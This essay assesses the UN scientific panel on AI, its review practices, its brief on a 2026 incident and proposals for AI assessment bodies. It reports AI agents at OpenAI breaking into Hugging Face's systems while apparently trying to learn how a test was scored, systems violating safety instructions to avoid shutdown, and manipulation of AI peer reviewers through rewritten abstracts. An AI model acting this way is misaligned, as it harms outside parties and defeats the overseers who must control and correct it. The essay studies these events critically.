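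The panel also discloses little about its funding and its members' interests. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the panel has not published the declarations. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier disclosure might not have prevented that story, but it would have made it easier for the panel to respond.

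They find it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports as they do IPCC summaries. This worry looks overstated, because the resolution contains no approval step and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Governments do control the schedule, though, because they decide when the Global Dialogue meets.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method, its members' interests, records of its deliberations and its replies to expert comments. They also want calibrated confidence language, a conflict-of-interest committee, pooled funding and a clearer separation from the digital office. Some of these changes would hardly slow the panel down. It could post declarations of interests and donors' amounts in a day, and a page on how it reaches conclusions would not take much longer. Replying to expert comments would take the most work, as IPCC authors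 have found.

Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the report's framing in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He objects that the panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention the people who build them. He thinks policies based on the report will overlook these people too. However, he also quotes a line in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", so the report does not leave people out entirely. An outside review would probably have raised his point before publication, although IPCC reviewers have had little success in changing how a report frames an issue.

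### The case for publishing in July

The panel had less than five months between its appointment and the Geneva meeting. A single IPCC-style review, with eight weeks for comments and time to revise, would have taken up most of that time. Governments also had the 2026 AI Safety Report, but Bengio had dropped bias, privacy and the environment from that edition. The Preliminary Report covered all three, as well as agriculture, education and languages.

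At the launch, Bengio defended speed by saying that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, during which the models improve. He thought the caution that had earned economic institutions their good reputation might no longer be appropriate. He also defended keeping the panel's science separate from policy, citing the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries as a warning. That is a good argument against letting governments approve the text, but it is not a reason to skip review by other scientists.

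The panel was open about the report's limits. It called any snapshot of AI provisional and promised to update the report during the year. Ressa told journalists that the numbers ran through May and that "in this field, that already feels like a while ago". The officials presenting the report were less careful. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "the science is here", and told governments not to wait. Labelling a report "preliminary" does little to convey its limits if the people promoting it talk as though the matter were settled.

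Three weeks before the report was published, Oweke was fairly hopeful because the panel could choose its own working methods and report formats, which the IPCC cannot easily do. But Oweke thought the panel's scientific credibility would depend on rigorous ways of selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, and that decisions made before the first annual report would settle whether the panel carried authority. In June the UN still called the July report the panel's "inaugural annual report", but it was published as a preliminary report, with the first comprehensive report to follow in 2027. This sensible change gave the panel almost another year to write its rules.

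### How the findings have aged

The report was behind the news on the day it came out. Tucker and colleagues describe how an American export-control order in June forced Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. The models came back the night before the report's launch, and a journalist asked why the panel had no recommendation on checking new models before release. Ressa replied that the panel did not make recommendations and pointed to its page on Mythos, but that page covers a preview version from April.

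The panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Retraction Watch (October 2026) then reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI had released manuscripts that month with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The panel's figure is still correct but no longer very informative, because the last few points on a test matter very little after such a release. The panel had warned that more and more tests were becoming too easy for AI.

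The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This was cautious even in July, when METR's figure for the most recent models was already shorter. The panel also wrote that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks, although METR's estimate for the best model had passed a full working day in February. AI has also improved quickly at less tidy work, but from a lower level. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

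The wording about AI systems resisting control became outdated fastest. In July, the panel wrote that systems had violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". By September, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio was describing an incident "in a real system, not a laboratory".

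The findings on who controls AI have lasted better. The panel reported that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Data centres take years to build, so the panel's figures would have been nearly as useful if a careful review had delayed them.

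### Plans for 2027

According to the *Preliminary Report* web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then, the panel plans to consult other scientists and publish more thematic briefs, on subjects that may include the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules are effective. It also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Taking on such tasks could make its reports more useful to governments, but will not reassure anyone who doubts its independence.

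The panel still has time for a proper review, but not much. If outside experts had eight weeks to comment and the panel had a month to revise, it would need a full draft by about the end of January. Bengio's other team completed two stages of outside review within a year, so this is possible for a yearly report. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027, when governments will have seen only one full report.

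## The UN AI panel's brief on a recent incident

The panel published again within three months. On 21 September 2026 it released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about a breach that summer, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An AI agent carries out tasks on its own instead of just answering questions.)

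The date of OpenAI's fuller account comes from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosure of the breach | 0 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish fuller accounts | 36 |
| 21 September | The panel publishes its brief | 62 |
| 23 September | Bengio speaks to the UN Security Council | 64 |
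| 6 October | Three researchers publish a critique | 77 |

Neither AI body had responded to a particular event with a whole report this quickly. The Chair's note on o3 from Bengio took slightly less time, but it was only two pages long. Much of the evidence appeared on 26 August, which left the panel 26 of the 62 days to read it and to finish and agree on a text.

The panel was probably right to wait for the August evidence. Early accounts described one or two agents attacking Hugging Face, but METR found that about 700 had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If the panel had published in early August, it might have understated the number of agents by a factor of several hundred.

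### Publishing first and revising later

The panel calls the brief an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for documents it releases before its editors have finished with them. The remaining edits concern wording and formatting, so even an edited version would not show whether outside scientists had checked the argument. The panel's press release mentions no outside review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised to post updated versions of its brief at the same link and to list the earlier ones below. Publishing first and updating later has advantages over review before publication. Governments get the text while the incident is still recent, and anyone can criticise it, including people the panel would not have thought to ask. If the panel keeps the old versions available, readers can also see what it changed.

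The yearly climate indicators also go online before review, but their authors must answer the journal's referees before it accepts the article. The panel promised new versions but gave no date for them and did not commit to answering critics. Its members can therefore ignore an objection indefinitely, and nobody acts as a journal editor or an IPCC review editor.

Revision was supposed to compensate for the brief's speed, but at the end of September the panel's page listed only version 1. No second version or list of changes appears to have come out by early December, two months after a detailed critique. The panel may have found nothing to correct, or its members may have been busy with other work. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry dated 20 November in a UN innovation library, describes another of the panel's briefs, on what countries need in order to benefit from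 AI.

### How leaders and newspapers used version 1

The panel timed the brief for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders gather in New York. This gave it an audience that would have been gone a month later, but it also meant that many people would read about version 1 before any specialist had time to object. *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), published by the Pakistani newspaper The News International, was online by about half past eight that morning, New York time.

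The word "unravelling" comes from the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel wrote that the incident "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. In the next sentence, it restated this "in simple terms" as "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which turned an open question into a finding. Common Dreams used the same word in its headline, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026).

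The brief is more cautious than the headlines about it. The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. It also separates what happened in the summer from what might happen with more capable agents.

The UN's own news service also lost some of the brief's detail. The headline of *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Global Issues' reprint of the UN News story, reports a call for action, although the panel says it makes no recommendations. The story dates the hack of Hugging Face to "between May and July". The wider misbehaviour in OpenAI's training and tests spanned that period, but the attack on Hugging Face took about six days in July. The story also omits that the brief was an unedited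 version and contained no estimate of probability.

A second version of the brief would not correct any of these stories. Newspapers seldom update an article when the document it reported on changes, and the UN News errors were not in the panel's own summary. Publishing first works best for readers who check for later versions, which specialists may do but ministers probably won't.

Two days after publication, Bengio told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". He accused AI companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" while admitting that their products pose catastrophic risks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, Bengio (2026) went further in Transformer with an open letter to AI researchers headlined *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

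Bengio is entitled to his opinions, but the panel's reports are supposed to be non-prescriptive, and its co-chair was telling people what to do within three weeks of the brief. This would hardly reassure readers who already suspected that the panel had made up its mind about AI companies. Independent review matters more when an assessment's leader is also a campaigner, because it gives sceptics a reason to trust the text even if they don't trust the leader.

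### What the panel could check

The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. METR's investigation is the most valuable of these to an outsider because the investigators worked inside OpenAI and read the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains their methods.

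Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and the company invited them back in early August. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which METR thought greatly improved the final report. The panel's most important source had therefore gone through two rounds of questions and corrections before publication, and no one has shown that the brief went through as much review.

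METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. These arrangements seem reasonable for an investigation that needed OpenAI's cooperation, and METR disclosed them.

The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the affair and planned to prevent another. Yet the panel's account starts in May and includes the intrusion, so for those parts the panel presumably had to rely on what OpenAI had chosen to disclose. Forlini's headline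 noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

Hugging Face could independently describe what had happened on its own systems. The accounts of what happened inside OpenAI are less independent than they look, because OpenAI's report and METR's both depend on OpenAI's records. Agreement between the two reports is evidence that OpenAI described its records accurately, but not that the records were complete.

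According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry would require outside researchers to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that narrower first investigations can give the public basic facts sooner.

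The UN panel cannot make a company provide any of this. In two months its members could compare the published accounts, check that they had copied the figures correctly, question the investigators and judge whether other research supported their interpretation. They could not establish why the agents behaved as they did, and another year would not have helped much without access to the models and training data.

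This matters more for some of the panel's claims than for others. One of its main findings is that stopping this activity does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. That is true on almost any account of the incident, so it needs little checking, but it also gives a government little information. The panel's "more insidious and grave concern" is that agents may pick up their own goals from the way developers now train them, and may break safety rules on purpose. This is a claim about causes, and because the METR investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the panel has to support it with OpenAI's account and research on other models. Bengio was more cautious in the press release, saying that the incident, together with other observations, raised "serious questions" about training.

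### The critique of 6 October

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel misread the incident. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended, but in their view this system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They see the incident as a familiar failure of security and oversight that happened to involve an AI agent.

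They start by asking why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. They argue that once the panel had picked a case about agents and interpreted it in terms of "loss of control", it was bound to treat the problem as new and technical, and it then paid less attention to who built the system and what incentives they had to be careless. Salvaggio had made a similar objection to the Preliminary Report in July, so the panel had some warning.

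The panel may have chosen the case because it was unusually well documented. That would be sensible, but a well-documented incident is not necessarily typical. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is also a reason not to infer too much from one incident.

Tucker and colleagues' more specific complaint is that some of the panel's language attributes motives to software. The panel states that it uses words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying humanlike minds. But it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group, and compares their written reasoning to what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Tucker and colleagues think the agents' messages reflect only what text was plausible given their training and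 the situation.

They are right that the panel does not keep to its own caveat, but their alternative seems too strong. A message can be the product of training and still help an investigator predict what an agent will do next, and the agents METR studied attacked Hugging Face as well as writing about it. It is harder to tell whether the reasons the agents wrote down drove their behaviour. METR was fairly careful about this, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the test was scored.

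The dispute about misalignment is also partly about words. Alignment researchers use "reward hacking" for cases where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want, and the panel discusses it as one way that training can go wrong. Tucker and colleagues describe much the same thing when they write about agents taking harmful shortcuts to a fixed goal. A company can be at fault for building a misaligned system, just as a carmaker can be at fault for building a car with bad brakes.

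The panel also acknowledges the company's part in the incident. Its press release calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". Its caveat about wording, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, refers to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel and its critics disagree about emphasis, since the panel regards the training problem as graver and its critics regard it as a distraction.

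That emphasis could affect what governments do. Tucker and colleagues want governments to hold companies liable, which they could do without first settling whether AI might escape human control. The panel describes civil liability as one established way to make those responsible bear the costs. It then raises difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm to pay. It also considers how insurers could encourage safer behaviour, and reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. The panel could not have recommended liability without breaking its rule against policy advice, but it could have given the subject more space.

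On catastrophic risk, the panel reports that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others think them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues say this "presumed neutral position" is still used to justify concern, but they don't explain what a more neutral position would be. If the panel had omitted the subject, readers who take it seriously could have made the opposite complaint, and a made-up probability would have been worse. The panel also says that uncertainty about severe loss of control is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is correct but doesn't help readers decide how worried to be.

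Their last complaint is about the panel's "structural opacity", which Tucker and Dignum had also criticised in July. The brief gave the panel an early chance to respond. A short note on how the panel chose the subject, who had read the draft and whether any members disagreed would have taken very little time.

### Which objections review could have caught

Outside reviewers would probably have noticed the inconsistent language. A philosopher or computer scientist who disliked talk of AI motives could have marked the passages in an afternoon, and the panel could have reworded them without changing any finding. An editor would also have helped, because the grammar of the caveat as quoted makes the words "goal" and "cheat" follow from corporate choices, when the panel must have meant the behaviour. There are also small signs of haste around the brief. The panel's web page gives the brief's title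 in two forms, and the press release quotes a panel member, Qinghua Lu, repeating almost a whole sentence.

Review might also have led the panel to add a paragraph on why it chose this incident and to discuss liability more fully. At the IPCC, reviewers have been fairly good at getting authors to add missing explanations. Outside reviewers could also have judged whether the panel relied too heavily on its members' own research, which the members cannot easily judge themselves.

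The framing would most likely have stayed the same, as it did in the IPCC's 1.5°C report, and a panel with a few weeks to finish would have had less time to rethink its approach. Tucker and colleagues would have had to persuade the members that the brief should not be about misalignment.

Tucker and colleagues published 15 days after the brief. If the panel had sent them and a few others the draft on 21 September, allowed two weeks for comments and taken another week to revise, it could have published around 12 October. The brief would have been better written and perhaps fairer to the argument about corporate responsibility, but it would have come out too late for the leaders in New York. The panel could have made the same changes in a second version in October and still reached the leaders in September.

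## Proposals for combining fast and slow AI assessments

Researchers began proposing ways to combine speed with checking in 2024, before the UN panel existed, and have continued since. Five proposals stand out, and they differ mostly on the role of governments.

### Two reports instead of one

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that no single body can be rigorous, fast, inclusive and politically accepted at once. A report on many subjects will interest countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but it also gives governments more to argue about. Peer-reviewed sources are more rigorous but less current. Officials who help write a report are more likely to accept it, but they slow the work and may weaken its conclusions.

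The proposal would therefore divide the work between two organisations. The UN would publish a broad report every few years, with governments involved about as deeply as they are at the IPCC. Another organisation would publish a report on the risks of the most advanced AI at least once a year, and independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but do little else. The UN could formally request the yearly report as evidence for its own, but neither report would have to wait for the other or match its conclusions.

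Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the yearly report. National AI safety institutes have the technical knowledge but belong to a small group of mostly rich countries. The OECD is good at yearly reports, but China is not a member. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has a wide membership but often gets its money project by project. More than two years later, Britain still runs the secretariat of the AI Safety Report.

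Governments have not set up the proposed slow assessment either, since the UN panel writes a yearly report that no state approves. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that deep government involvement brings. So far the panel does not seem to have diluted that material, since its critics complain that it pays too much attention to such risks.

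In a policy brief, the United Nations University suggests that one panel could produce both short, targeted evaluations and comprehensive reviews. The UN's International Resource Panel, which studies how the world uses natural resources, already works this way. Some of its reports take less than a year, and others appear every four years. The brief's first author, Lucia Velasco, heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, but the brief is not official policy. The brief does not explain who would check the short reports, which is the harder problem.

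### A council of states that votes

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, was meant to give governments influence without letting one country hold up a report. It proposed four working groups of 15 to 20 experts, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for sustainable development. Each group would publish a report, an update six months later, and ad hoc reports on urgent subjects. A group could release its reports as preliminary drafts once its members agreed, and finalise them after consulting a central committee of experts with no current ties to government or industry.

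The central committee would write the annual report, and a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would vote on it. Approving the report or changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. Any state could record its disagreement in a footnote.

Under these rules, one country could not block publication but 14 could, and Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen if they did. The power to amend is more worrying because 27 states could overrule the experts, whereas wording approved at an IPCC meeting has to be consistent with the scientists' chapters. If the council mirrored the General Assembly, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 of its 40 seats. The bloc might never vote together on a scientific question, but no group of states should have the power to settle one.

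The footnotes are a much better idea, because a government could put its objection on record without changing the text for everyone else. Morse and colleagues would also let a council of companies and a council of civil society groups comment on the draft and add footnotes, if all members of the council concerned agreed. But their proposal includes no round of review for outside scientists, who would mostly have to respond to the preliminary drafts after publication. Officials would have eight scheduled working-group reports to read each year, in addition to the annual report.

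### Leaving it to researchers

Bommasani would give the job of finding consensus to NeurIPS, the research conference, and leave governments out. He thinks the AI Safety Report is the best available summary of the evidence and should remain so, but that nobody is working to resolve disagreements among scientists. He suggests that NeurIPS experiment with a year-round working group, a track for papers that survey opinion or reconcile conflicting studies, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

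His sample questions are narrow and technical. Regulators need to know which tests of AI models they can trust, and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its danger. Surveys could show how many researchers hold each view, which would be more informative than the UN panel's phrase "broad consensus".

More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, but a conference of AI researchers has less authority on jobs or child safety. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry money, and many attendees work for AI companies. Bommasani thinks it can manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because although a conference can stop a reviewer from judging a colleague's paper, it can't easily exclude everyone whose employer would gain from a particular answer about regulation.

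Bommasani also worries that parallel efforts to build consensus will divide scientists, whereas Pouget and colleagues want more than one body. Both may be right. Two summaries of the evidence can usefully be checked against each other, but if two bodies each announced what scientists agree on, governments could choose the version they preferred.

Only the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University proposed a separate body for peer review. Its *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) called for a panel of 35 to 50 experts, with a Scientific Advisory Board to provide "oversight and peer review". The panel would publish annual reports, studies of particular subjects every year or two, and "rapid response briefings" on urgent developments. Two of the four authors, Virginia Dignum and Jason Tucker, later criticised the UN panel for not showing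 how it had reached its conclusions.

The submission is only a few pages long, and it leaves out who would sit on the board, how long they would have and whether authors would have to answer them. Dignum and colleagues also wanted the panel to recommend policies and settle disputes over matters such as discrimination by algorithms. Companies and governments would then have much stronger reasons to fight over who sat on the panel.

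| Design | Who drafts | Who reviews | Who approves | How often | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report | Scientists, working with officials | Governments; otherwise not specified | Governments | Every few years | Speed and some independence |
| Pouget and colleagues: expert report | Independent academics | Not specified | The academics | At least yearly | Governments' commitment |
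| UNU | Independent experts | Not specified | Not specified | Yearly, plus short reports | Depth in the short reports |
| Morse and colleagues | Expert committee, using working groups' reports | Company and civil society councils | 40 states, by two-thirds | Yearly, plus half-yearly and ad hoc reports | The scientists' last word |
| Bommasani | Researchers at NeurIPS | Referees for papers; otherwise not specified | Researchers | Yearly | Governments' involvement and breadth |
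| Dignum and colleagues | 35 to 50 experts | Scientific Advisory Board | Not specified | Yearly, plus rapid briefings | Distance from policy disputes |

Most of these designs are vague about review by outside scientists. They cover who should have power over the text much more thoroughly than who would find the mistakes in it.

### Whether governments should approve the text

The best argument for government approval is that only governments can act on most of the findings. An official who has spent a week going through a draft understands it and has to defend it at home. Pouget and colleagues think the process of reaching agreement is valuable in itself, because many of the participants also work on AI in other negotiations.

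Neither good science nor an approval meeting guarantees that governments will accept a report. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, which criticised industrial farming. Governments went through its summaries at a meeting in Johannesburg, but the United States, Canada and Australia still rejected the result. UNU attributes the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policies. AI affects even larger interests.

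Opponents of government approval can point to the 2025 meeting in Hangzhou to agree the outlines of the next climate assessment. Before any of the assessment had been written, some delegations pushed to weaken or remove scientific language they had previously accepted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. Pouget and colleagues, who favour government involvement in the UN report, admit that politics is most likely to dilute findings where scientists are very uncertain, as with the likelihood of future scenarios. Much of what governments want to know about advanced AI is similarly uncertain.

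I think the strongest objection to having delegates negotiate and approve a summary on AI is that its sentences may not stay useful for long. The IPCC's statement that humans have warmed the planet is as true now as it was in 2021, so the summary was worth two weeks of negotiation. But a sentence about what AI agents can do may be out of date within days of its approval.

That suggests dividing the work by how fast findings change, instead of by subject as Pouget and colleagues do. Every three or four years, governments could approve a few pages on matters that change slowly, such as why tests of AI mislead or how few countries have most of the computing power. Experts would report on everything else without government approval. Governments would no doubt argue about which findings belonged in the approved pages, but the experts could keep publishing in the meantime.

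The UN's scientific committee on radiation uses a simpler process. It lets governments comment on drafts but not approve them, and the General Assembly then acknowledges its reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues doubt this would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. Still, a round of government comments followed by a resolution would give states a part in the process without giving any of them a veto.

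### A major model released a month before publication

Suppose a company releases a model in June that is far better than anything described in a report due in July. The slow UN report that Pouget and colleagues proposed would already be with governments for approval, so its readers might wait years for an assessment of the model. The yearly report, written by academics, could include a note at the front, like the one Bengio added for o3. This works reasonably well for officials who read both reports.

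Under the Oxford design, the working group on capabilities would meet about twice that month and could quickly issue an ad hoc report as a preliminary draft. The annual report would probably go out unchanged, because the council of states meets only three times a year and would have to vote on new text. Governments would get the draft quickly, but newspapers would report it before specialists could object, as happened with the first version of the UN panel's brief.

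How quickly NeurIPS could respond to a new model would depend on the release date. The conference meets in December, so for a model released in November the organisers could add a survey question and hold a debate, though the papers would be months old. After a June release, the working group could start discussing the model at once but would not present its conclusions until December. The short reports UNU has in mind would also be slow to cover a new model if they took as long as the Resource Panel's.

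The Umeå design is the most promising because it combines rapid briefings with a standing board that could check them. Board members could read ten pages in a week. But Dignum and colleagues do not say whether the briefings would go to the board. If they did not, the briefings would be no better checked than the Oxford drafts.

A month after a model's release, though, most of the evidence about it still comes from the company that built it, however the councils and boards are arranged. Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would receive confidential data from companies, remove commercial secrets and pass the rest to scientists. In this example, that might help more than another round of review.

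The report's writers could also publish a narrower update, a single page listing which findings in the July report the new model puts in doubt, without trying to assess the model itself. Outside experts could check that few claims in days, and officials would know which chapters to distrust.

### Whether AI can shorten the work

AI tools might make some of these compromises unnecessary if they could speed up drafting and review. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested the use of AI for drafting in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to assess the stability of the Atlantic's main system of ocean currents. The assistant wrote an outline and first drafts, drawing on a collection of about 1,660 papers, and the scientists then revised the text through 104 versions.

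The scientists finished a report of about 8,000 words in 46.5 hours of combined working time. They estimated that this normally takes 100 to 200 hours, so the AI assistant would have made the work two to four times as fast. They kept most of the AI's material but contributed 58% of the final text, and the references grew from 26 in the AI's section drafts to 67. The assistant had trouble combining numbers from different studies, missed caveats, made errors in the reference list and tended to give in when the scientists disagreed with it.

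The time saving is uncertain. No second group did the same job without AI, and the logged hours exclude any reading people did outside the program. The scientists who estimated how long the work would normally take co-wrote the study with staff of Google DeepMind, which built the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 38% of respondents thought the assistant had made them at least seven times as fast. That would mean more than 300 hours of normal work, which does not fit the scientists' estimate. The models are now a year old, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

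The trial also ended before expert review, with a text that the scientists thought was ready for it. Faster drafting would still matter, because IPCC authors spend more time revising between review rounds than outside reviewers spend reading the drafts.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies in which AI cut the human work of screening titles and abstracts for relevant papers by 33% to 93%. That range is too wide to plan with, and the hours saved don't show how many important papers the software missed. The IPCC background paper refers to a Wellcome Trust report that found a lack of rigorous evaluations of such tools. But climate authors need some kind of help, because their literature doubles every five or six years.

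The same paper suggests that software could sort review comments and send them to the right people. Working Group III's last volume drew 22,000 comments from experts and then 32,000 from experts and governments. Training such software requires thousands of labelled examples. The IPCC's published comment files might supply them, but the paper reports no trial of the idea.

Sorting would save authors some of the tedious spreadsheet work they complained about after the 2021 volume. It would not have prevented the false glacier date, because the authors answered David Saltz's objection without changing the text.

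### Rules on AI use, and ways to cheat

The IPCC would not currently allow the method that Buck and colleagues tested. Under its October 2025 guidance for the report on cities, authors should not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching and translation if they check and document the results. A table classifies common uses as permitted, cautious or prohibited. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and staff check everything the authors submit. The UN Environment Programme also barred AI-generated text from the latest edition of its *Global Environment Outlook*.

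These rules may change. The IPCC (2026) organised a workshop in Reading in February to help guide authors of the next assessment on methods, including AI. The workshop's background paper lists things AI "cannot" do, such as judging the quality of a study or assigning confidence ratings, and claims that gradual improvement will not remove these limits. That is a bold prediction, given that the paper also describes new AI capabilities as emerging monthly. A better reason for the rules is that named scientists have to answer for the text, which they can do more convincingly if they wrote it.

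People can also manipulate AI reviewers. Li and colleagues took 80 rejected conference papers and used AI to rewrite only the abstracts. About 38% of the papers then got significantly better ratings from AI reviewers, with average gains of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost about a dollar. The reviewers were small, cheap models, but rewrites made for one model often worked on others.

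An assessment that used AI to choose its sources would be open to the same trick, since a company could reword the abstracts of its safety reports until the software ranked them highly. The comment process could also be manipulated. An AI model could have produced a thousand versions of the climate coalition's text on methane, and the IPCC's authors would have had to answer each one without knowing that they all came from one source.

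An AI panel would also have a conflict of interest that the IPCC does not, because it would be using one company's model to assess evidence about that company and its rivals. Models from several developers would help, as long as people still made the decisions.

For now, the safest way to use a model is probably to have it check each sentence of a draft's summary against the chapters before publication. It could flag mismatches like those in the UN panel's Preliminary Report. An author could look up each flagged sentence in a minute or two, so a false alarm would waste little time.
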